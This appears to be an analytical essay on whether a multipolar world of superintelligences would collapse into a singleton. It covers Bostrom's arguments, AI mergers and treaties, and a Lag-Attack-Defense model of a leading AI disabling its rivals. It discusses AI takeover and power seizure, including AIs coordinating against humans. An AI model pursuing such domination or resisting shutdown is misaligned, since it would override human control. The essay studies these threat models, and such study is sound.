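# Would a world of several superintelligences collapse into a singleton?

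## What a singleton is and how the argument runs

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several companies and governments are working towards advanced AI at once, so the first superintelligence might soon be followed by others of similar power, with different goals and owners. A multipolar world is one with several independent powers, none of which can dictate to the rest. Some writers on AI expect a multipolar world of superintelligences to be brief. They think one system would overtake the others, or the systems would merge, or they would coordinate so closely that they acted as one agent. The result would be a *singleton*, in the sense the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word.

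### Bostrom's definition

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Bostrom borrowed the word from set theory, where it means a set with only one member. The agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, internal or external, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

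Many singletons could exist in the same universe if they were too far apart to affect one another. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach.

Within those limits the concept is very broad. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine so powerful that nothing else could threaten it or thwart its plans. Two of Bostrom's cases have no ruler. In one, every sufficiently advanced individual or culture comes to accept fundamentally the same values, and the "agency" consists of those values and everyone who holds them. In the other, a moral code that requires its followers to favour one another becomes universal. Once enough agents follow it and monitoring is practical enough, the holdouts do better by joining. Bostrom counts this case as a singleton only if the code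 is prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour at the level of world society.

A singleton could also contain many independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A machine singleton might only enforce a few background conditions, such as security, and be almost undetectable in daily life. All these forms share the ability to solve global coordination problems, for example by stopping an arms race that every participant would rather avoid.

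Because the term is so broad, the prediction that a singleton will form is easier to fulfil than it sounds, and we can infer little from it about how many separate minds and interests the resulting world would hold.

### Four kinds of collapse

Writers who predict that a multipolar world will collapse into unity have at least four different events in mind.

The simplest route to a singleton is conquest. One agent gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination, and destroys or subdues the rest. This meets Bostrom's definition if the winner can also prevent new challengers from arising. An AI that wiped out every rival but could not stop a laboratory from building another would lack the first of the two powers the definition requires.

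Merging means replacing several agents with one successor built to pursue a compromise between their goals. Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, suggested that any society of AIs might do this voluntarily. The best-known fictional treatment is AI 2027, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In one of its endings, the leading American and Chinese AIs jointly design a successor called Consensus-1, which takes over the hardware of both. A merger that includes every major power produces a singleton, while one that includes only some of them leaves fewer, larger rivals. Dai noted that minds unable to merge could instead rewrite themselves to share a common goal, with a trusted third party checking that everyone had done so, but that this process might stall once only two blocs remained, because there would be no third party left.

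In a third kind of collapse, the agents stay separate and keep their own goals, but under rules that none of them can break. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a sequel of sorts to AI 2027, describes such a case. Three rival AIs agree to divide space beyond Earth, half to one and a quarter to each of the others. They then build an enforcer, also called Consensus-1, which comes to run on most of the world's AI chips. Once the enforcer works, no party can overturn the arrangement, so it fits Bostrom's definition. For most of a year before that, the treaty depends on inspectors, idle data centres and mass surveillance, and it could break down at any time. There is no singleton during that period, because rules that a strong party can abandon do not amount to an agency at the highest level.

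The last kind is unity toward outsiders only. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, imagined 20 superintelligences with different goals sharing a world with humanity, and expected them to cooperate with each other but not with humans. Such a group is an *effective singleton*, meaning several formally separate agents that act as one agent, at least toward outsiders. It does not meet Bostrom's definition, because if members could still turn on one another, nobody in the group has the power to prevent internal threats. It might meet a looser definition, such as the one in Pablo's (2022) entry on the Effective Altruism Forum wiki, which requires only that humanity behave roughly like a coherent agent. The distinction may matter little to humans facing the group, but it matters a good deal for predicting how long the group would hold together.

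### The argument in steps

With these distinctions in place, the argument that planning for many powers is wasted effort runs as follows.

1. Several superintelligences come to exist, and at first none can dictate to the rest.
2. At least one route to unity operates among them.
3. Whatever comes out at the end of that route behaves as one agent.
4. So the multipolar period is short.
5. So analysing it is pointless.

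Step 2 is strong because it requires only "at least one" route to work. A critic who showed that AIs cannot merge would still have to deal with conquest and treaties. But the routes do not support step 3 equally well. A conqueror is one agent from the start, while parties to a treaty are one agent only in the matters the treaty covers and may compete hard over everything else.

Step 4 adds a claim about speed, which the earlier steps leave open. Bostrom's *singleton hypothesis* is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton, and he thought this more likely true than not. The hypothesis doesn't say when this will happen, so a reader can accept it and still reject step 4. For example, a multipolar period of a thousand years would be consistent with the hypothesis but not with step 4.

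Steps 1 to 4 are predictions about AI systems, whereas step 5 is a judgement about what is worth studying. It does not follow from them without a further premise, roughly that nothing done during the multipolar period affects what comes afterwards. Published versions of step 5 tend to be narrower. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that people should help present-day laws survive into an era of capable machines, because machines that kept the peace among themselves by law might respect human property under the same law. Dai (2019), in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, answered that AIs able to merge would not need laws among themselves, so work in Hanson's direction would likely be futile. This conclusion applies to only one project and depends on AIs being able to merge.

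### Some decision theory and game theory

Most of the routes to unity rest on a few ideas about how agents choose. A *utility function* gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Since agents rarely know what their acts will lead to, they also need probabilities. The *expected utility* of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

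$$EU(\text{act}) = p_1u_1 + p_2u_2 + \dots + p_nu_n$$

The theory's basic rule, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. Suppose an AI has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war for all the resources within reach, and gets nothing if it loses. If its utility equals its share of the resources, war has an expected utility of 0.6, and the AI will refuse any peaceful split that gives it less than 60 per cent. If its utility is the square root of its share, so that each additional gain matters less than the one before, war still has an expected utility of 0.6, but so does a guaranteed 36 per cent share, because the square root of 0.36 is 0.6. The second AI is far easier to make peace with, though its odds of winning are the same. Whether real AI systems would fit the theory is an open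 question. Even as an account of rational preference, the theory faces four major challenges, which a companion entry under the same title (2022) lists as infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk.

The *prisoner's dilemma* is the standard model of a bargain that fails although both sides would gain from it. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game. In early 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, they persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in succession, and Albert Tucker later supplied the story about prisoners to explain it to an audience of psychologists. The same structure fits two AIs, A and B, that have agreed to limit their weapons. Each can comply or cheat, and the payoffs might look like this, with A's first:

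| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A cheats** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B complies, A gets 4 by cheating and 3 by complying. If B cheats, A gets 1 by cheating and 0 by complying. Cheating is better for A either way, and the same reasoning holds for B, so both cheat and get 1 each when they could have had 3. This outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*: neither player can do better by changing only its own move. If an enforcer takes 2 points from anyone who cheats, A gets 2 instead of 4 by cheating when B complies, and −1 instead of 1 when B cheats. Complying is then better in both cases. A singleton can solve coordination problems in this way, which is also why rivals might agree to create one.

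Whether AIs have anything to bargain over depends on whether their conflict is zero-sum or positive-sum. In a *zero-sum* game, one side's gain is the other's loss, as in poker. In a *positive-sum* game, both sides can come out ahead, as in ordinary trade. War destroys resources, so two AIs can both gain by avoiding it. Suppose A would beat B with a probability of 60 per cent, the prize is 100 units of resources, and fighting would destroy 20 of them. A then expects 48 units from war and B expects 32. Any peaceful split that gives A between 48 and 68 units leaves both better off than fighting. This range disappears if each AI cares only about how far ahead of the other it is, because anything that helps one then hurts the other equally. Conquest would be the only route open to such AIs, so the merging and treaty routes need AIs that want resources for some purpose of their own.

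### How the idea developed

In 2005 Bostrom wrote up informal remarks he had published in 2002, and the resulting note appeared in a philosophy journal in 2006. He treats AI as one of several possible causes of a singleton, alongside molecular nanotechnology and the long historical trend towards larger political units.

In July 2008, Dai turned the discussion towards bargaining between AIs in a message to SL4, an email list where early writers about superintelligence debated. He compared the AIs to two companies that can either trade or merge. He proposed that a merged AI would maximise a weighted average of the original utility functions. He acknowledged that this reasoning might seem to equate intelligence with optimising for a goal, a view he had argued against.

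Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* is mostly about a single dominant system. One chapter covers multipolar scenarios, and it ends with the question of whether a singleton might still form, including by treaty, after a world of many AIs had come about. *Superintelligence 17*, an online reading-group guide to the chapter, points out that the book's limited coverage of such scenarios probably does not reflect a wider consensus, and names Hanson as perhaps the most vocal advocate of the view that multipolar outcomes are more likely. The guide also gives one practical reason why these scenarios are harder to study, which is that they require an account of how the agents interact in addition to everything one needs to know about a single agent.

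In 2019 Dai returned to merging and its consequences for AI safety. One was that an AI that lets humans shut it down or alter it might be unable to merge with one that does not. That June, a sequel, Dai's *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, described a route that works even for AIs without an explicit utility function. Copies of one system, all loyal to the same person, could profitably take over much larger parts of the economy than any company now holds. Yudkowsky's 2022 list contained the boldest claim so far, that any system of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent.

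AI 2027, published in 2025, included a merger in a scenario with specific dates, and a sequel followed in early 2026. In his commentary on the sequel, its lead author described trying one ending without a jointly built enforcer and another in which the enforcer upheld the interests of many nations. Both ran into problems, and he could not tell whether that reflected a lack of imagination or a real feature of the world. He had also taken the idea of the enforcer, Consensus-1, from AI 2027, so the agreement between the two scenarios is weak evidence that AIs would actually merge. A January 2026 reply to this line of argument begins with the point that an AI able to beat any one of its rivals might still lose to several of them together, and that rivals clever enough to see it pulling ahead would have strong reason to combine.

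## Bostrom's reasons for expecting a singleton

The singleton hypothesis, which Bostrom was already discussing in the 1990s, predicts only that a singleton will eventually form, not what its goals will be. In a 1998 message to the Extropians email list, Bostrom wrote that a singleton could adopt any of a large number of goals, including letting everyone pursue their own goals without coercion. His reasons for thinking the hypothesis more likely true than not therefore have little bearing on whether a singleton would be good.

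He set out most of them in the 2005 note and added several in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*.

### The trend towards larger political units

Bostrom expected a singleton partly because he extrapolated a historical trend. Humans lived first in hunter-gatherer bands, later in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and states have since set up regional alliances and international bodies.

In his 2005 lecture *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, the anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated that independent political units were most numerous around 1500 BC, when there were about half a million, most of them single villages. He counted only 193 remaining. If the decline had been steady, the number would have halved about every 310 years, and at that rate it would reach one around the year 4350. Carneiro did not project a date, but he said in an interview that a world state would take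 hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, if it came at all.

In *Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data*, Peregrine, Ember and Ember (2004) analyzed 289 archaeological traditions and found that political integration had risen along a quadratic curve for 12,000 years. They extended the curve and concluded that a world state was likely by AD 5000. *Upward Sweeps in The Historical Evolution* (2005), a paper on cities and states since the Iron Age, likewise predicts that the expansion of states will probably end in a single state.

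Since 1945, however, the number of states has risen. The United Nations had 51 founding members and now has 193. Some of the later members, such as Italy and Japan, already existed in 1945, but most of the increase came from the break-up of empires. In 1960 alone 17 countries joined, 16 of them in Africa, and in 1991 the Soviet Union split into 15 states. Extrapolating the membership figures as mechanically as the older ones would give more than 700 states by 2110. Large states also broke up before modern times. *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses*, a study of settlements and states since the Bronze Age, treats rise and fall as normal and reserves the word "collapse" for cases where every society in a region declines and stays down for a long time.

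Bostrom could reply that integration has continued above the level of the state, through the international bodies on his list. How far integration has gone depends on how it is measured. In a note to *Superintelligence*, he compared a tribe of a hundred people with today's largest states, which have more than a billion. That is an increase of seven orders of magnitude, and one more would put everyone in a single state. But the tribe may have held a thousandth of all the people then alive. Measured by share of world population, which Bostrom thought more suitable, the increase may be as little as two orders of magnitude.

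A trend is a better guide to the future if we know what caused it and whether the cause will last. Carneiro attributed this one to war in places the losers could not leave. In the Amazon basin, where farmland was plentiful, a defeated village could move away and start again. In the river valleys of coastal Peru, with desert on both sides, the losers had to submit, so villages became chiefdoms and chiefdoms became kingdoms. On this account, unification should continue as long as humanity is confined to one planet, but settlements in space would again give the losers somewhere to go. Carneiro also held that societies never give up their sovereignty voluntarily. If he was right, the trend supports the conquest route and counts against the treaty route.

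History contains no example of the last step, from a few great powers to one. Every large state developed with rivals outside its borders, which gave its members a reason to stay together. A world state would have no outside rivals, so the past success of large political units is weak evidence about whether consolidation would stop at one power, three or ten. A trend that takes thousands of years is also no evidence that a multipolar period would be short.

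### Technology, need and catastrophe

Bostrom's next reason was that some technologies would make central control easier. He named better surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control, communications and AI. A ruler could use them to find conspirators, and parties to a treaty could use them to check that the others were complying. He noted that cryptography has the opposite effect because it lets people hide what they are doing, and it matters more as more of life and the economy moves online.

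By 2014 Bostrom was unsure whether detection of treaty violations would outpace concealment. Inspectors can visit a nuclear reactor, but digital minds designing a weapon might leave hardly any physical trace. A leader could defeat even perfect lie detection by ordering subordinates to break a treaty and hide the violation from her, then erasing her own memory of the order. Regular tests of officials' intentions would prevent this only if they began before anyone had made such arrangements. Surveillance is therefore a reason to expect a singleton only if detection outpaces concealment.

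He expected the demand for a singleton to grow as global coordination problems became more pressing. Besides arms races, these included a race to colonise space in which the competitors burn up most of the resources they reach, and evolutionary competition that produces creatures nobody would have wanted. But a problem that only a singleton can solve may go unsolved. *Superintelligence* acknowledges this, citing overfishing, trade barriers and military spending as present-day failures to cooperate despite the potential gains.

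Bostrom acknowledged in the 2005 note that a singleton also has costs. When a single state adopts a ruinous economic system, its people can leave, its neighbours can overtake it, and reformers have other societies to copy. Under a bad singleton, there would be no other societies to flee to, compete with or copy. An attempt to create a singleton by force might also start a war between great powers. Bostrom accepted that if the costs and risks exceeded the benefits, "enlightened resistance" might make a singleton less likely.

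A catastrophe might overcome such resistance. The League of Nations and the United Nations, the two most ambitious attempts at limited world government, grew out of the two world wars. Bostrom suggested that a war fought with weapons of mass destruction could speed up the next attempt. But both precedents fell well short of a singleton, because the victors kept their armies and their independence.

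His remaining point concerns what happens afterwards. A singleton with good enough surveillance, mind control and other security technology might prevent internal challengers from ever emerging, and so last forever. Permanence matters a great deal to any claim about the end state. Suppose that in every century without a singleton there is a 1 per cent chance that one forms. If singletons never break up, the chance that one exists after a hundred centuries is

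$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

and it keeps rising towards certainty. If each singleton instead has a 3 per cent chance per century of breaking up, then in the long run one exists only a quarter of the time. The calculation also assumes that the 1 per cent chance never fades. It would fade if independent groups settled distant star systems that no central power could reach.

### A second technological leap

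Chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* describes three ways a world with several machine powers could become a singleton. One is a further breakthrough. Bostrom supposed that the first machine intelligences might be *emulations*, software that reproduces the workings of particular human brains. Emulations working as researchers could then invent a far more capable, self-improving AI. Whoever built it first might gain a decisive strategic advantage, even if the leading powers had previously been too evenly matched for any of them to gain one.

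The argument is that a short lead matters more when research is faster. Suppose two powers each take a year to reach machine intelligence, and one gets there three days before the other. At that pace, a three-day lead is worth little. But digital minds might do research thousands or millions of times faster than humans, so the next breakthrough might take only an afternoon. The leader would then have the finished technology while its rival was still days from starting.

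Bostrom saw that this reasoning fails if secrets also spread thousands of times faster, because the rival could steal the design almost as soon as it existed. The leader's advantage depends on how sudden the breakthrough is relative to everything else happening at the time, so a general acceleration does not increase it.

He also speculated that a power would be more willing to use a decisive lead at this stage, because it would have superintelligent advice about its options and less to fear from retaliation. A digital population that lost nine-tenths of its members could restore them from backups.

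All this assumes that a large second leap remains to be made, which won't be true if the first superintelligences are already close to what physics allows. One reader in the discussion of *Superintelligence 17* suggested that fast-growing digital populations and continual redistribution might also prevent a leap, by leaving nobody with enough spare capital for difficult AI research. That seems a weak barrier while large states and firms still exist, because a single well-funded project would be enough.

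### Superorganisms

Machine intelligence might also change how large an organisation can usefully become. Bostrom first argued, very generally, that a revolution of this size would unsettle the existing political order, and that the added uncertainty is a reason to give a singleton more credence. This reasoning applies only to someone who began by thinking a singleton unlikely, since more uncertainty should make a person who already thought one likely less confident. Bostrom also allowed that the changes might favour fragmentation.

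His specific argument, which he took from Carl Shulman, is stronger. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) defined a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for their shared aims.

Shulman gave several reasons why a copy of a human mind might agree to its own deletion. Some people believe that what matters in survival is psychological continuity. For them, being deleted and replaced by a copy saved the night before would be no worse than waking up after a night of drinking with no memory of it. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards a related view, that a traveller survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Other people might regard deletion as death and accept it for a cause, as soldiers do.

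Whoever chose the minds to emulate could select for such attitudes, and training could strengthen them. Even a mind that cared only about its own future copies would want them to be loyal to one another. If A splits into B and C and cares about both equally, A will probably get most of what it wants if B and C also care about each other equally.

Copying alone does not produce this loyalty. Bostrom pointed out that a copy of a selfish man would care about itself rather than him, so the two would have different goals. A group is a superorganism if its members share a goal, and they need not be copies or even emulations. Creating one requires a partial solution to the problem of controlling an AI's goals.

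A firm can use members who accept deletion in ways that other workers would resist. It could save an emulation when it is most rested and alert, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. The firm could also try different kinds of training on thousands or millions of copies, keep the best, and delete the others. Repeating this many times would produce gains that build on one another.

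Loyalty also becomes cheaper. Human organisations pay for managers, audits and bonuses because their staff have interests of their own. A superorganism could test one emulation exhaustively, copy it a billion times, and delete each copy before experience had changed its values. Carneiro describes a human precedent in his lecture. Large chiefdoms tended to break up because the conquered chiefs stayed in office and waited for a chance to leave. Powhatan, who ruled 163 villages in Virginia, replaced such chiefs with his brothers, half-brothers and sons, but copies of one mind would be much more reliable than relatives.

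Competition would then spread the arrangement. If anyone can copy a worker, wages fall to the cost of running one, and a lineage with even a modest advantage can outbid the others for computer hardware. A country could ban superorganisms, but if the economy doubled every few weeks, that country might soon be at the mercy of one that allowed them.

Shulman added a military case in which a surprise attack would destroy the enemy completely, but the enemy's retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. This would be a disaster for individuals who care about their own survival. A superorganism would regard the loss as routine, because it could replace its dead as it built new hardware with the spoils of war. Deterrence might therefore fail, though only if enough hardware, industry and backups survived for the winner to rebuild.

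The argument favours large blocs because a group of copies can grow without becoming less loyal. A human army of a billion would hold many different opinions, whereas a billion copies of a loyal emulation would share its values. Shulman imagined a state with one police copy for every other resident. Bostrom noted that a group of copies has a narrower range of talent, though separate training could turn copies of one versatile mind into accountants, engineers and whatever else the group needed. He also thought the group's advantage would shrink wherever the law let employers delete workers without their consent, since ordinary firms could then copy and delete just as freely.

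Rival superorganisms could still be as hostile to each other as any two states, and each would be harder to divide from within. Shulman therefore needed a further step to reach a singleton. He proposed that blocs could police an agreement with joint inspection teams made up of copies from every bloc. The teams would be regularly reset to a saved state so that they could not carry secrets home. He found it plausible that emulations would attempt this to escape ruthless competition, and that they would have to succeed before dispersing into space.

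### Economies of scale

Dai's *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* applies similar reasoning to whole economies. Large firms already have an advantage in many industries because they spread their fixed costs over more sales, and because some products become more useful as more people use them. Mergers between monopolies can also remove waste. If one monopoly sells parts to another, each adds its own mark-up, and the final product becomes too expensive for some buyers. A merged firm can supply itself with parts at cost.

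Firms nevertheless stop growing, because coordination costs rise faster than the number of people involved. A simple model shows the effect. Suppose each worker adds a value of *a*, and every pair of workers costs *c* to coordinate. A firm with *n* workers has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so its net value is

$$V(n) = an - c\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

One more worker adds *a* but creates *n* new pairs, so hiring is worthwhile only while *a* is greater than *cn*. The firm therefore stops growing at about *a*/*c* workers. If *a* is 1,000, the limit is 1,000 workers when *c* is 1 and 100,000 when *c* is 0.01. If *c* is zero, there is no limit.

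In effect, Dai claimed that AI workers who all shared the chief executive's aims would bring *c* close to zero. Office politics, monitoring and efforts to prove trustworthiness all arise from differences in values, and would disappear without those differences. Considering efficiency alone, he saw no reason why copies of one AI should not control everything. He expected some countries to realise this, nationalise their productive resources, place them under a single AI and outcompete countries that refused.

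Shared aims would not remove every disadvantage of size. Workers with identical goals would still have to pass information to one another, and copies would share the same flaws. The argument also leaves out why large blocs would become a single one. If several countries reorganised in this way, all of them would become more productive and none would necessarily pull ahead. Economies of scale would produce a singleton only if one country adopted the system much earlier or ran it on much better AI. Otherwise, a singleton would require the countries to agree on whom a shared AI should obey.

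### Unification by treaty

The last route to a singleton that Bostrom describes in chapter 11 is an agreement among superintelligent powers. They would have a lot to gain from one, since they could avoid wars, settle space at the best pace instead of the fastest, and test new AI designs properly before using them. Agents with limited wants would also prefer a guaranteed share to a risky fight.

The parties would have to detect cheating, which is difficult for the reasons already described, and punish it. Bostrom suggested that they all jointly design an enforcement agency to do the punishing, and this agency would in effect be the singleton.

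They would also have to agree on terms, and greater intelligence may not help with that. Bostrom gave the example of two people who can make a dollar between them if they cooperate, but who get nothing if each insists on 60 cents. AIs might be able to make irrevocable commitments and prove to others that they had. One that moved first could commit to rejecting any deal that gave it less than 99 per cent of the gains, leaving its partner to choose between 1 per cent and nothing. The partner could protect itself by committing to refuse unfair offers, but only if it moved first. If both had committed to incompatible demands, there would be no deal and possibly a war.

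Bostrom hoped that the parties would settle on some obvious standard of fairness. He saw no clear reason why hard bargaining would long delay an agreement if the parties were going to reach one at all, so he thought a singleton might emerge by treaty almost immediately after a multipolar start. If they never agreed, one faction might win a war and form a singleton around itself, or the conflict might continue indefinitely and no singleton would form.

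## How a leader could disable its rivals before they can defend

Negotiating a treaty takes time, and an AI that reached superintelligence well before the others might not wait for one. It could disable all its rivals while they were still unable to stop it. This is the fastest proposed route to a singleton, and it depends heavily on the length of the leader's head start.

### What makes an advantage decisive

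Bostrom calls an advantage decisive if it is sufficient for complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have conquered the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating rivals is also harder than destroying them, because the leader must survive their retaliation. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) uses a stricter definition, under which the leader must have an effective countermeasure to every possible move by its opponents.

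The AI researcher Paul Christiano doubted that a small group could get that far. In a guest contribution to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), another instalment of the online reading group on Bostrom's book, he argued that new technologies usually spread. He estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world.

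One reader objected that a project need not outproduce the world if it can neutralise a small part of it, such as the major armies. Another cited Cortés and Pizarro, who each overthrew an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Others replied that epidemics and large numbers of local allies accounted for much of their success. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 project, answered that an AI could find local allies too. Christiano replied that the world would probably be much better prepared by the time human-level AI looked close.

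The Spanish conquests do show that wealth and population are poor guides to who can disable whom. Timing may be a better one.

### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a model around timing in *The Polarity Problem*. The paper is a draft, and Kirk-Giannini's publication list on PhilPeople includes no journal version. In the simplest case there are two AIs. The first tries to disable the second before it becomes a threat, and the second tries to protect itself. The outcome depends on four lengths of time:

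- *Takeoff time* (TT) runs from the moment an AI comes into existence until it is pursuing its own goals and is able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
- *Lag time* (LT) is how much later the second AI begins its takeoff.
- *Attack time* (AT) is how long the first AI then needs to plan and carry out an attack.
- *Defence time* (DT) is how long the second AI needs, after its own takeoff, to put a defence in place.

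An attack here means any action that permanently disempowers a rival without a defence. A completed defence stops all attacks.

Start the clock when the first AI begins its takeoff. It can attack at TT + AT. The second AI starts later, so its defence is ready at LT + TT + DT. The first AI wins if its attack comes sooner:

$$TT + AT < LT + TT + DT$$

Takeoff time appears on both sides, so it cancels, leaving

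$$AT < LT + DT$$

In the model, a ten-year takeoff delays both AIs equally and leaves the gap between them unchanged, which is surprising because people often assume that a fast takeoff favours a single winner. But this result depends on nobody interfering in the meantime. A government that saw a foreign project nearing success could sabotage it by ordinary human means, and a longer takeoff would give it more time to do so. Speed can also matter indirectly, because an AI that is already superintelligent when it begins to act on its own will probably plan an attack faster than one that is not, which shortens AT.

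The formula favours the attacker, since the second AI has only AT − LT in which to build its defence. If an attack takes 30 days and the lag is 20, the defence must take less than 10. If the lag is longer than 30 days, the attack arrives before the second AI has finished its takeoff, so no defence is fast enough. The model also understates the defender's task in one respect, because it treats a finished defence as permanent, whereas real defenders have to keep up with new kinds of attack.

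In the model, a single winner is certain if either the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein used this to turn rough guesses into a minimum probability. The three durations can be ordered by length in six ways, and the second AI can survive only in the two where the attack time is longest. Someone who expects a lag of months, but attacks and defences that take days, might give each of those two orders a probability of 4 per cent, so the probability of a single winner would be at least 92 per cent. It could be higher, because the lag and the defence time can add up to more than the attack time even when each is shorter. For example, a lag of 20 days and a defence of 15 days take 35 days in total, which is too slow against an attack that takes 30.

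### Two worked examples

Guessing at the durations themselves can give a more exact answer. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treated each duration as a normally distributed random variable. In one of their examples, which we can read as days, the lag has a mean of 15 (standard deviation 3), the attack 30 (standard deviation 3) and the defence 3 (standard deviation 1).

The first AI wins if DT + LT − AT is greater than zero. The mean of that quantity is

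$$3 + 15 - 30 = -12$$

If the three durations are independent, their variances add, even though one of them is subtracted. The standard deviation is therefore

$$\sqrt{1^2 + 3^2 + 3^2} = \sqrt{19} \approx 4.4$$

Zero is about 2.75 standard deviations above the mean of the normal distribution, so the probability of a single winner is about 0.3 per cent.

The other example has a mean lag of 60, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, with standard deviations of 3, 1 and 1. Defence time plus lag minus attack time (DT + LT − AT) then has a mean of 57 and a standard deviation of about 3.3. Zero is 17 standard deviations below the mean, so a single winner is practically certain.

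The main difference between the two examples is that the lag is ten times the attack time in the near-certain case and half the attack time in the other. Between these ratios, small changes in the lag can have large effects. If the mean lag in the 15-day example rose to 27 days, the probability of a single winner would go from 0.003 to 0.5, and at 39 days it would reach 0.997.

The probabilities in both examples are close to 0 or 1 because the assumed spreads are narrow. If the standard deviations of the lag and the attack time were 7 days instead of 3, the probability of 0.003 would rise to about 0.11. Nobody can predict to within a week how long a superintelligence would need for an attack, so a realistic estimate would usually be much further from 0 and 1 than in either example.

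Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein nevertheless made a provisional case that both the lag and the defence time will probably exceed the attack time. Their argument about defence time relied on computer security research, which suggests that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little. If a system has 100 flaws and each side finds one at random, the chance that the defender has fixed the flaw the attacker found is 1 per cent. If the defender finds 95, the chance is 95 per cent. Heavy investment can therefore favour the defender, and any power with a superintelligence would have the means and a strong motive to invest heavily.

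Some defences would also need human cooperation. New institutions and treaties can take years to negotiate, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that superintelligence might not speed this up dramatically. An AI with permission to secure its own systems could be ready far sooner than one whose owners had to agree on a joint response with other countries.

### When the AIs can choose

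In the basic model, the first AI attacks whenever it can. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein went on to let each AI weigh the possible gains and losses and choose the option with the highest expected utility. Let *V* be the utility of a successful attack, *F* that of a failed one and *N* that of not attacking. If the attack succeeds with probability *p*, the AI attacks when *pV* + (1 − *p*)*F* is greater than *N*, which means when

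$$p > \frac{N - F}{V - F}$$

Suppose victory is worth 100 to an AI, peace 50 and a failed attack 40. The AI will attack if its chance of success is better than one in six. If retaliation makes a failed attack worth −100, it needs a chance better than three in four. If a failed attack leaves it no worse off than peace, any chance of success is enough.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein thought victory would be worth far more than peace and failure would be only somewhat worse than peace, so they expected leaders to attack unless failure carried a substantial penalty. But these values depend on the AI's goals. If an AI with modest goals values victory at 100, peace at 90 and failure at 40, attacking is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 83 per cent.

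The second AI will nearly always defend itself, because losing everything is much worse than building a defence it turns out not to need. It could attack instead, but its attack would start late, so it would succeed only if AT + LT were less than DT. It would also risk being defenceless when the leader struck.

We have assumed so far that each AI knows whether it is ahead. Suppose the first AI has a 20-day lead, an attack takes 10 days and a defence takes 5. An AI that knows it is first can expect to win by attacking, because its attack would finish on day 10 and its rival's defence would not be ready until day 25. If the second AI attacked, it would finish on day 30, but the first AI's defence could be ready by day 5. For an AI that thinks it is equally likely to be first or second, defending looks better, because its chance of winning by attacking is at most about half and it has more reason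 to fear an attack than an AI that knows it is first.

In this model, secrecy about who is ahead helps keep the peace. Political scientists usually expect the opposite, because rivals who know each other's strength can find a bargain that both prefer to war. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assumed that the AIs would not bargain, mainly because of the *commitment problem*, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep it. The weaker AI could hand over resources in exchange for peace, but the leader would then be stronger and would still gain by attacking. If the AIs could make binding promises, they would have much less reason to attack in this model.

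More rivals also make an attack less attractive. The leader must satisfy a separate condition, AT < LT + DT, for each of them, and dividing its resources between the attacks lengthens AT. If it had an independent 90 per cent chance of defeating each rival, it would have a 59 per cent chance of defeating all of five rivals and a 35 per cent chance of defeating all of ten. The chances might not be independent, because rivals that use similar software may share weaknesses. Rivals that are far behind make little difference, since their long lag gives the leader time to reach them. Close rivals are the main obstacle, and they might also combine against the leader.

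### Turning a short lead into a decisive one

The model takes the lag as given. Many people who expect a single winner think instead that a small lead would grow, because the leading AI would improve itself and each improvement would help it make the next. For that to work, capability must double in much less time than the gap to the nearest rival. If both AIs double their capability every *d* months and the leader is *L* months ahead, the leader is always

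$$2^{L/d}$$

times as capable. With a lead of three months and a doubling time of six, that is only 1.4 times. If capability doubled every week, the same lead would make the leader about 8,000 times as capable.

There are several reasons to doubt that doubling times will be so short. Training a new model can take three to six months, however quickly an AI thinks of improvements, and building chips and power stations takes longer. Returns also seem to diminish, since each further reduction in a model's error has required multiplying the resources used for training. If growth slows as capability rises, the rival catches up. The leader must also turn its intelligence into power before the rival catches up, but winning elections and accumulating wealth take years. An AI might avoid some of these delays if it could learn continually, as people do, or improve the software around its core model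 without retraining the model.

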